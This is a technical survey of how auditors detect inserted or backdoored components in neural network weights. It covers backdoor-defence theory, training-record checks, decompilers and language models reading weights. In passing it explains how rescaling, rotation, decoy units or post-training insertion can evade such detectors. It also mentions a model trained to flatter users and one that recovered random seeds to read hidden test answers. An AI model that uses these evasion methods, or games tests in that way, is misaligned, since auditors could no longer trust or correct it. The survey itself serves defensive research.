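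Naming the inserted answer also assumes that the model has been edited. An earlier paper by the same group, *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024), trained classifiers on a model's internal activations and output probabilities to tell edited facts from unedited ones. Its method needed a list of facts to check, and it left detecting whether a model had been edited at all to future work. The 2025 paper partly answers that question by removing between 0 and 15 pieces from a matrix, letting the model continue 100 unrelated passages each time, and counting the different continuations. For GPT-J the average was 1.37 with the original matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. For Llama 3 the gap was smaller, 1.36 against 1.84. These averages suggest a usable signal, but an auditor would also need to know how much unedited models vary.

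### Why a clean statistic proves little

Every mark described so far depends on how a function is written in weights, and the same function can be written in many other ways. Suppose a ReLU neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and an outgoing weight of 1. Multiplying the first by 0.37 and dividing the second by 0.37 changes the weights to 0.37 and about 2.70 but leaves the output the same for every input. Han and colleagues describe families of weight settings that encode one function in this way. Some ordinary processing steps also move a model between such settings. For example, engineers often fold the scaling factors of a normalisation layer into the next weight matrix, which would turn round numbers into irregular ones without anyone intending to hide them.

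Rewriting the same computation with different weights can change one statistic without changing another. Rotating a compiled model's residual stream, for example, removes most of the zeros from its weights but leaves every matrix's eigenvalues unchanged. A count of zeros would therefore distinguish the compiled model from its rotated copy, but WeightWatcher's exponent would not.

Built components can also lack the marks from the outset. Rivadeneira Quintero's agent was allowed to use averages of the model's activations as weights, which are not round numbers. Learned components can also carry the marks. The weights in Gao and colleagues' sparse transformers are mostly zeros because a training rule forced them to be. Chawla and Dhiman trained their story network under constraints that kept its sums to whole numbers. A test that counts zeros or integers would probably classify both as built.

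A flag from a weight statistic is still useful, because it identifies particular matrices to test with exact patching. The absence of a flag is much weaker evidence. It means only that any built-in component does not take the form that the detector's designers expected.

### When learning provides a defence

Inserted behaviour can be made hard, and in some cases practically impossible, to detect, even for someone who can read every weight. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask under what conditions a defender can nevertheless succeed. They allow the attacker to modify the model in any way at all, so the theory covers built and learned changes alike. It takes the form of a game about functions that answer 0 or 1:

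1. The attacker chooses an original function f from some class, and a distribution of inputs.
2. A trigger x* is drawn at random from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a second function f* from the same class. It must give a different answer from f on the trigger, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs overall.
4. With equal probability, the defender receives either f and a random input, or f* and the trigger. The defender can examine the function's full description and sample its answers on other inputs, and must say which case it is.

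A defence is possible only because the trigger in step 2 is random. If the attacker knew the trigger before choosing f, they could choose an f that returns 1 on the trigger and 0 everywhere else, and an f* that returns 1 on some other random input and 0 everywhere else. The attacker would have removed a special case at the trigger instead of adding one, and the defender would receive the same kind of pair whether given f or f*.

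The main theorem says that the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(1/2, 1 − Θ(d · ε))

where Θ hides a constant factor and d is the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of the class, a standard measure of how hard a class is to learn. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of answers. Rules of the form "answer 1 above some cutoff" have a VC dimension of 1. A suitable cutoff can give either answer on one number, but no cutoff gives 1 on the smaller of two numbers and 0 on the larger. The theorem means that defence works if the inserted change affects far fewer than one input in d.

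In the proof, the defender relearns the function from a limited sample of its answers and predicts its answer on the input in question. If the sample has at most 1/(5ε) inputs, it has at most a one in five chance of containing an input where f* differs from f, so the defender usually reconstructs the original behaviour. The defender repeats this with new samples and reports a trigger if most of the predictions disagree with the function's actual answer. With a VC dimension of 1,000 and a change that affects one input in a million, each sample has about 200,000 inputs, and with enough repetitions the defender wins at least 98 per cent of the time. If the change affects one input in a thousand, the theorem no longer guarantees a result much better than guessing.

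That procedure can take exponential time. Christiano and colleagues show that it becomes fast whenever a fast learning algorithm exists for the class. They also construct a class that is easy to defend but hard to learn, so the converse does not hold. Under cryptographic assumptions, they prove that no fast defence exists for the class of all polynomial-size Boolean circuits. Large neural networks can implement such circuits, so there is no general guarantee for them either.

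A defence that uses the structure of the function is sometimes faster than one that relies on learning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to its input until it reaches a leaf, which holds the answer. If inputs are random strings of bits, a leaf 20 tests deep receives about one input in a million, so even a tree with 1,000 leaves sends at most 0.1 per cent of inputs to leaves that deep. A special case for a single trigger needs a deep leaf, so the defender can evaluate the tree once and treat the input as suspicious if the path is long. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence. They have few examples and would like more.

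The theory's assumptions differ from the conditions of auditing a mixed model. The defender only has to judge one input when the model receives it, not certify the model in advance. The trigger is random, whereas someone who builds a multiplication module chooses what activates it. The defender must also be able to relearn the original function, which for a language model would mean training a comparable model on its outputs. If an auditor had the resources to do that, the method would in principle work on the multiplying Qwen. A copy trained on the model's ordinary output would not learn to multiply 20-digit numbers, so the two would disagree on such prompts. They would also disagree on any learned skill that the sample happened to miss, so the method detects rare behaviour whether it was built in or learned.

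Christiano and colleagues study backdoors partly as a model of an AI system that behaves well only when it appears to be in training. They point out that a defender against such a system usually has access to the whole training process, which the defender in the game lacks, and that this access may be enough to find a trigger that inspection would miss.

### Checking the training record

A record of training can show that nobody wrote a model's weights by hand, provided it establishes that a specified procedure turned specified data into the final weights. Retraining the model and comparing the final weights can't confirm this, because two runs of the same procedure from different random starting points end with different weights. But a checker can repeat a short stretch of training almost exactly, given the weights at the start of that stretch and the data in the order used.

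An earlier method, Proof-of-Learning, relied on this, but later researchers showed that a cheat could forge passable records with less computation than honest training requires. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) adds safeguards for scientific projects. The developer first publishes the data, architecture and procedure of a run. During training, the developer records gradient statistics at every step and, after each pass through the data, publishes a cryptographic fingerprint of the saved weights so that any later change to them can be detected. A verifier then applies two checks.

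The first check compares the recorded statistics with those of a run the verifier carried out independently. It is good at catching tampering that affects every step. For example, if a developer reverses the sign of 30 per cent of gradient entries, one of the statistics falls to about 16 per cent of its value in an honest run. The check cannot catch a developer who skips part of the training and fills the gap with slightly altered copies of genuine statistics. The three detectors that Nguyen and colleagues tried ranked such a fabricated run as more suspicious than an honest one with a probability of at most 0.56, where guessing gives 0.5.

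The second check repeats part of the computation. The verifier picks k short segments at random, reruns each from its saved starting weights, and compares the result with the weights saved at the segment's end. If a share s of the run never took place, the chance that all k segments are genuine is at most (1 − s)^k. With ten segments, a run with 30 per cent missing should pass at most 3 per cent of the time, and in the experiments 2 to 4 per cent passed. Catching 95 per cent of runs with 10 per cent missing would take 29 segments. With both checks, *SciCheck* reached F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on three types of network and rejected at most 4.4 per cent of honest runs, though nearly all of this accuracy came from the second check.

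Nguyen and colleagues tested altered gradients, corrupted labels and fabricated runs, but not inserted weights. Rerunning a segment should expose an insertion, because training would not reproduce it. However, an insertion takes up only one segment, and in these experiments the verifier would have had only a 1.5 to 12 per cent chance of drawing that segment. The published protocol also doesn't require the submitted model to be the one the recorded run produced, so someone could train honestly, add a component afterwards and submit the altered model with a genuine record. Nguyen and colleagues propose to close this gap by checking that each segment starts from the weights the previous one ended with, and that the last weights match the submitted model. Those comparisons need only the fingerprints, and would expose any component added after training.

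Verification required 1.5 to 2.3 times the resources of training the model once, mainly because of the verifier's own run, and the largest network had 500,000 weights. Verification also needs a record to check, so an auditor who has only downloaded a model could use it only if the developer had published the fingerprints during training.

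## Reading the program back from the weights

A weight statistic can identify an unusual matrix but not what the matrix computes. Researchers have tried to recover the whole program in two ways. Some decompile the network, translating its weights into a program with the same behaviour. Others give the weights to a general-purpose language model and ask it what the network does.

### A decompiler for Tracr models

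Tracr compiles programs into weights, so it can supply unlimited pairs of programs and weights for training a model to recover the program from the weights. In *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, Thurnherr and Riesen (2024) generated about 533,000 random RASP programs, compiled them, and trained a transformer to predict each program from its compiled weights.

The programs had between 5 and 12 lines. The decompiler, adapted from a speech-recognition model, receives each weight matrix as one long vector, with the matrix's shape, position and role. It then writes four symbols for each line of code, which give an operation and up to three inputs. Thurnherr and Riesen ran two tests on 1,000 new programs. In one, they supplied the correct earlier symbols each time the decompiler predicted the next. In the other, the decompiler had to continue from its own output.

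| Result | Correct earlier symbols supplied | Continuing from its own output |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the original program | 30% | 26% |
| Compiles | 60% | 91% |
| Behaves like the original program | 41% | 73% |

Only the last column matters in practice, because someone with unknown weights has no correct symbols to supply. The decompiler probably does better when it continues from its own output because it can stay consistent with its earlier choices. For instance, if two lines are independent, either can come first, but later lines have to refer to the right one. The paper's abstract takes its figure for identical programs from one test and its figure for equivalent behaviour from the other.

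Many of the programs that differed from the original were still correct. One decompiled program took the absolute value of a variable where the original replaced negative values with zero. The variable was a count and could never be negative, so both programs gave the same result.

Thurnherr and Riesen warn that trained transformers, unlike Tracr models, have dense and unstructured weights, and that their decompiler has about a thousand times as many parameters as the models it reads. Even for built components, its training data is narrow because it all comes from one compiler. The decompiler would probably fail on a compiled model with a rotated residual stream, and there is no better reason to expect it to work on weights written by a language model.

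### Decompiling trained transformers

Huang, Bakalova and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP*, developed a method for trained transformers that doesn't need example programs. It rewrites the entire network as a program in a dialect of RASP, then removes everything that the network's behaviour doesn't depend on:

1. Replace each layer normalisation with a fixed linear operation, adjusted to keep the network's outputs close to the original.
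2. Give a separate variable to every path by which information about tokens and positions can reach a component. In the first layer, a head's queries can depend on the token or the position, and so can its keys, so each head needs four select operations.
3. Attach a trainable gate to each part of the program, and remove the parts whose gates can close without changing the outputs much. This works like Edge Pruning.
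4. Replace the remaining matrices and MLP operations with simple ones from a library, such as "the same token" or "the previous position", wherever the program still behaves like the network.

If the layer normalisations are exactly linear, the program after step 2 computes exactly what the network does, but its length grows exponentially with the number of layers. Huang and colleagues trained two networks to find the most frequent letter in a string. The full program has 56 lines for the one-layer network and 16,201,616 for the four-layer one, so in practice the method expands and prunes the program in stages.

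Pruning reduced both to equivalent three-line programs. An attention head averages the one-hot vectors of all the letters, which gives each letter's share of the string. The network then outputs the letter with the largest share. For the string a, b, a, c, the shares are 1/2 for a and 1/4 each for b and c.

The program for copying a string without repeated letters uses attention twice. It first records, at each position, which letter came just before. It then finds the position whose recorded letter matches the current one and outputs the letter there. If the string is c, a, t and the network has just written c, the match is at a, because c came before it, so the network writes a next. Researchers had already found by hand this mechanism, called an induction head, in trained language models.

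Huang and colleagues trained their networks on inputs of up to 50 tokens and tested whether they generalised to inputs of up to 150. They counted a decompilation as successful if, on at least 90 per cent of inputs, the program matched the network's predictions throughout. Among the cases where a network generalised, the method succeeded on all eight algorithmic tasks and on 9 of the 14 formal languages. It also failed on the six tasks and languages where no network generalised.

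Huang and colleagues attribute those six failures to the networks, which probably rely on heuristics that no short program describes. But the method also failed on five languages for which the network did generalise. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the method can miss a short program, for example if the layer normalisations can't be made linear. This happened with brackets nested up to three deep, although the networks for depths of 2, 4 and 12 decompiled. An auditor therefore can't tell from a failed decompilation whether the network lacks a short program or the method missed it.

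A successful decompilation can also leave out a component, because pruning relies on sample inputs and would discard any component that none of them activates. The program from step 2 would still contain the component, but perhaps among millions of lines.

Thurnherr and Riesen tested their decompiler only on compiled models, and Huang and colleagues tested theirs only on trained ones, so these tests don't show which kind is easier to decompile. Huang and colleagues' method could be applied to both. A Tracr model has no layer normalisation, so step 1 would be unnecessary and step 2 would be exact. Step 3 might have trouble with Tracr's saturated attention, because the trainable gates depend on gradients.

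### Language models that name a network's task

A general-purpose language model can identify what a network does from its weights without having been trained on pairs of programs and weights. In November 2026, Takehi and colleagues at MIT gave GPT-6 Astra the 17,253 weights of a small trained network and asked which game it played. Astra had no tools and couldn't run the network. It answered with 99 per cent confidence that the game was Breakout, in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball at a wall of bricks. It was right about this network and three others.

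The prompt labelled the input channels with roles such as "agent" and "moving objects". In *LLMs are not superhuman at reading and writing neural network weights*, Goedecke (2026) used three lines of Python to calculate how strongly the first layer responded to each square of the games' 10-by-10 grid, and plotted the result as a heatmap. In the Breakout heatmap, the squares for the player form a horizontal line along the bottom. Goedecke thinks a person could identify at least three of the four games from these pictures.

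Astra was nevertheless reading the weights. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* reports that Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each named the right game 12 times out of 12, but did no better than chance after the researchers shuffled the weights within each matrix. The researchers then trained networks on three games of their own. Astra worked out where things were on the board but mostly missed how the games worked, such as what each action did, and it often named a familiar game that didn't fit.

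Smaller models can do some of this too. In *Qwen 3.8 27B on my laptop can interpret model weights, too*, Willison (2026) had a much smaller model read one of the networks. The Turing Institute ran a larger test of the same model in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. The model was right in 50 of 132 attempts, compared with 17 of 116 on shuffled weights.

Maier sorted the MIT experiments by strength of evidence and put naming the game among the weaker ones because it rested on four answers. Another weak result concerned a language model trained to flatter its users. Astra failed in all four attempts to identify this model from the weights alone. Once it could also see attention patterns on texts of its choice, it was right three times out of three, which would happen by chance one time in eight.

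The best evidence that Astra can read a mechanism from learned weights comes from three small transformers that process text one character at a time. Astra identified the heads that copy earlier text, and its list exactly matched the heads found by measurement in all three models. It used Python to multiply weight matrices, following a method that Elhage and colleagues published in 2021. A language model can therefore find a learned component when a known calculation reveals it.

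In *The 'Astra can read and write weights to improve Qwen' post is misleading*, Honnibal (2026) objects that the MIT post treats very different procedures as one ability. Astra named the games from raw numbers, but it used Python to study the transformers. The most publicised experiment also involved running the model.

### Answers from memory

A reader can also name a network's task by recognising a familiar setup. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed gave Claude Opus 5.5 the weights of image classifiers with about 125,000 parameters. Two had been trained on CIFAR-10, a standard dataset of small photographs in ten classes, and Opus named the dataset with at least 90 per cent confidence.

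Ahmed then renumbered one network's outputs without changing its computation or accuracy. The vehicle classes moved from outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus found from the weights that these four outputs belonged together, but it named them from memory, using the classes that usually have those numbers. It called the outputs for automobile and truck "deer" and "horse", and all nine of its interpretations of class pairs were wrong.

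Similar mistakes occurred on less familiar data. One network classified satellite images of land with 99.57 per cent accuracy. Opus described it as a classifier of animal photographs and interpreted the output for trees as "frog".

Opus was much better at calculating what had happened in training. It inferred that one network's training had stopped after about three updates. Such networks keep a running estimate of each channel's variance, which starts at 1, and each update retains 90 per cent of the old estimate. After three updates, 0.9³, or about 0.73, of the starting value remains, and Opus found this number in the weights. A component written from scratch would normally have no such traces. Their absence might help an auditor recognise that the component was built, but it would not reveal what the component does, and a designer could add fake traces.

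Most of these tests used a single attempt, and Opus couldn't run code. Tracing 125,000 weights by hand may be impossible within one reply, so the results don't show how well Opus would read the same networks with Python.

### Decompiling networks that a language model wrote

Language models are much better at explaining networks that other language models have written. Takehi and colleagues had asked Astra to write a network for a small version of Breakout in one reply, without tools or any training. It averaged 517 points, compared with 25 for a network of the same architecture that they had trained by reinforcement learning for 500 million steps. (The trained network was a weak opponent, since other researchers have reached about 679 with a better-tuned version of the same algorithm, though perhaps with different scoring.)

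In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, three new networks by Astra scored 514, 550 and 307. Astra's networks for a mirrored and an upside-down version of the game averaged 515. The network for the standard game scored almost nothing on these versions, so Astra had not simply recalled a known set of weights.

The replication team then gave Astra's original network to two language models, Claude Opus 5.5 and a fresh session of Astra itself, and asked each for an equivalent Python program. The models could analyse the weights with code but could not run the network. Both finished within about six minutes, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states the team tested.

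The two models' explanations of how the network works also matched. Two units register the ball's direction, and four others compute the column where it will come down. The second layer moves the paddle to that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. This matches the design Astra described when it wrote the weights. The models produced equally accurate programs when the team told them nothing about the game.

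The network is easier to follow because only 815 of its 20,486 weights are nonzero. The units that choose the move have weights of 200 to 1,000, so they are always fully on or fully off. This saturation makes attribution patching difficult, but it makes the network easier to decompile, because a program can replace each unit with a yes-or-no condition. Claude's own Breakout network uses weights of 3 and −3 in the corresponding units, and rules can reproduce it exactly only for positions that can occur in a real game.

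The team also obtained matching programs for networks that play badly, including one that scores about 1 point, so a written network doesn't have to work well to be readable. But these decompiled networks were all written. A fair comparison with learned weights would have the same models decompile a trained Breakout network with the same architecture and a similar score.

### An edit without a program

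Takehi and colleagues' best-known result, the edit to a small Qwen model, involved much less reading of weights than the post's title suggests. The model often repeated itself until it reached its limit of 32,768 tokens, and 93 per cent of its answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, were that long. After Astra changed 0.016 per cent of the weights, that share fell to 33 per cent and accuracy rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

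Astra found the edit with the help of activations. It wrote pairs of short texts, one repetitive and one not, and ran them through the model. The difference between the average activations gave a direction u in the residual stream that was associated with looping. An MLP layer's output is a sum of the columns of its last matrix, each multiplied by the activation of one neuron. Astra changed a column w to

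w − α (u · w) u

With α = 1, the column no longer pushes the residual stream along u. Astra chose α = 6, which turns a push of 1 towards looping into a push of 5 away from it. It edited 64 columns in each of two layers. Each column has 1,024 entries, so the edit covers 2 × 64 × 1,024 = 131,072 weights.

Wang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) show in *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* that this is a form of activation steering, an established technique in which researchers push a model's activations along a chosen direction. Here, the strength of the push depends on the current activations. Barry's linear program kept Astra's direction and chose only the columns and the size of the changes. The result scored 51.7 per cent on MATH-500, compared with 50.9 per cent for Astra's edit in the same test. Barry then replaced the direction with one that a simple repetition detector calculated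 from the model's own text, so only the choice of layers still came from Astra. This version scored 47.8 per cent.

Maier counts the improvement among the solid results because the researchers measured it on many problems and released complete logs. But he notes that they made only one attempt at each budget of model runs, and that more runs didn't always help. With 25 runs, Astra's edit reached only 14.1 per cent on MATH-500, while the edit described above had a budget of 50. The post also has no comparison with simpler remedies, such as changing how the model samples its words. According to *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, the gain shrinks sharply under other sampling settings.

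This edit contains no program to recover. An auditor with the original weights could find the direction, but would have to run the model on suitable text to learn that the direction is related to repetition.

### Built and learned weights in one benchmark

*Generalization, Explainability and Limitation of Weight-Space Programming* (Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani, 2026) has the broadest comparison among these studies of how well a language model handles built and learned weights. Its benchmark, WEBench, has 210 tasks on small networks, such as finding a network's largest possible output, repairing damage or merging two networks into one. The language model can write and run analysis programs, but it can't train anything and can run the networks at most 50 times.

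Astra passed 1,218 of 1,461 attempts. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani call weights "constructed" if a program wrote them, so these networks count as built. The table also separates tasks by whether the correct answer depends on real data that Astra never saw, such as hidden photographs. The middle row follows from Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani's published totals.

| Weights | Answer depends on unseen data | Passed | Failure rate |
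|---|---|---|---|
| Built | no | 478 of 478 | 0% |
| Learned | no | 226 of 241 | 6% |
| Learned | yes | 514 of 742 | 31% |

(The last row includes seven attempts in which Astra received no weights and had to write a classifier from the names of its classes.)

Learned weights seem to be harder to read than built ones mostly because some of their answers depend on unseen data. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani identify six groups of tasks that they could reasonably have classified differently. With all six reclassified, Astra passes 259 of 261 attempts on learned weights when the answer doesn't depend on unseen data, and 481 of 722 when it does. Learned weights are then almost as easy to read as built ones when the answer doesn't depend on unseen data. The benchmark can't show how much of the difference comes from the unseen data, because it has no built networks whose answers depend on such data,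 and its built and learned networks perform different tasks.

One generator of built networks combined several counters with a small state machine, then shuffled and rescaled the units to disguise the design. In one task, Astra had to find how many steps a network's outputs take to repeat. The answer could exceed 10 trillion steps, but a single run showed only 1,024. Astra read each counter's period from the weights and solved the resulting equations. For example, if an output switches on when a counter with period 3 is at 2 and a counter with period 4 is at 1, it switches on at step 5 and then every 12 steps. Astra passed all 20 attempts without running a network.

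This suggests that a designer can't reliably hide a small program from a language model by reordering and rescaling the network's units, although the same changes can make a weight statistic misleading. But the largest built network had only about 2.4 million parameters, and Astra knew what to look for in each network. An auditor of a large language model would have far more parameters to examine and wouldn't know what to look for.

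#### How readings of learned networks fail

In the failures that Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani examined in detail, Astra had relied on an unchecked assumption or used a check that couldn't reveal the mistake. In one task, Astra had to combine pairs of similar dog or cat breeds into single classes by rewriting a classifier's last layer. It used the average of the two breeds' weights, or something close to it, and failed all ten times.

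A small example shows why averaging fails. Suppose the weights for one breed are (4, 0), those for its partner are (0, 4), and those for an unrelated breed are (3, 0). A photograph of the first breed produces the features (1, 0), so the first breed wins by 4 to 3. The average of the pair is (2, 2), which scores 2 and loses to the unrelated breed. Taking the larger weight in each position gives (4, 4), which scores 4 and wins. This rule worked on eight of the ten networks. Astra found the rule itself after the researchers told it that the features were never negative.

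In another task, Astra had to merge two classifiers in which half of the retrained units did nothing useful on real photographs. In the harder versions, these units had been trained to respond strongly to artificial images. Astra used images it had generated itself to judge which units mattered, so it often kept the wrong ones. As the researchers strengthened the misleading training, Astra's successes in ten attempts fell from 10 to 7, 3 and 2. Simple rules that kept the units whose weights had changed most succeeded in 29 of the 30 attempts with misleading units. A learned component can therefore be a decoy, and an auditor who tests a language model's interpretation of the weights only on artificial inputs may not notice.

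Newer models make fewer of these mistakes. Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani gave seven other language models 30 attempts, chosen from those on which Astra had done worst. Astra 6.2 passed 29, compared with Astra's 13. Some of the improvement was likely chance, since the researchers had selected for Astra's worst results and did not run Astra again. All five commercial models, including Astra, passed the nine attempts on built weights, but their scores on the 15 that depended on unseen photographs ranged from 1 to 14.

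#### Clues left in the files

A language model can also get the right answer from information the tester accidentally left in the files. Early versions of some WEBench tasks contained trained networks in which a few weights still had their random starting values. Astra tried to recover the seed of the random-number generator from these weights 25 times and succeeded 15 times. It could then recreate the starting weights and, in one case, read off the hidden answers.

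Sharifi-Zarchi and Bahmani excluded these attempts and rebuilt the tasks. When Astra had to name a classifier's shuffled outputs, its successes fell from four out of five to none. Anyone who tests a language model on a mixed model should look for similar clues. For example, if the tester saves the built component in a different number format from the learned weights, the language model could find the component without understanding anything about it.

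### Looking for backdoors

An auditor may care more about whether someone has tampered with the model than about the whole program. Language models can sometimes detect tampering without being able to explain it. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Astra read the weights of small language models as text, without running any code. It picked out a model poisoned during its original training in 10 of 10 attempts and one poisoned by later training in 7 of 10. With malicious adapters, it succeeded in 23 of 32 tests. It could not name the trigger or say what the tampering made the model do in any of the tests.

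These were all learned backdoors. To judge how far to trust a warning from such a reader, an auditor would need to know Astra's success rates, how often the reader flags clean models, and how common backdoors are.

Even a low rate of false alarms is a serious problem where backdoors are rare. As a made-up example, suppose a language model flags 85 per cent of backdoored models and 2 per cent of clean ones. An organisation uses it to check 100,000 models, and one in 1,000 has a backdoor:

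| | Number | Share flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 100 | 85% | 85 |
| Clean | 99,900 | 2% | 1,998 |

Only 85 of the 2,083 flags (about 4 per cent) would be correct. If one model in ten had a backdoor, about 83 per cent of flags would be correct at the same error rates.

If one model in 1,000 is backdoored, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about one in 1,200 for half of the flags to be correct. A test on a few hundred clean models could not establish a rate that low, even with no false alarms. The detection rate also holds only for backdoors like those in the test that measured it, so a rate measured on learned backdoors does not reliably estimate how often the same reader would flag a built component.
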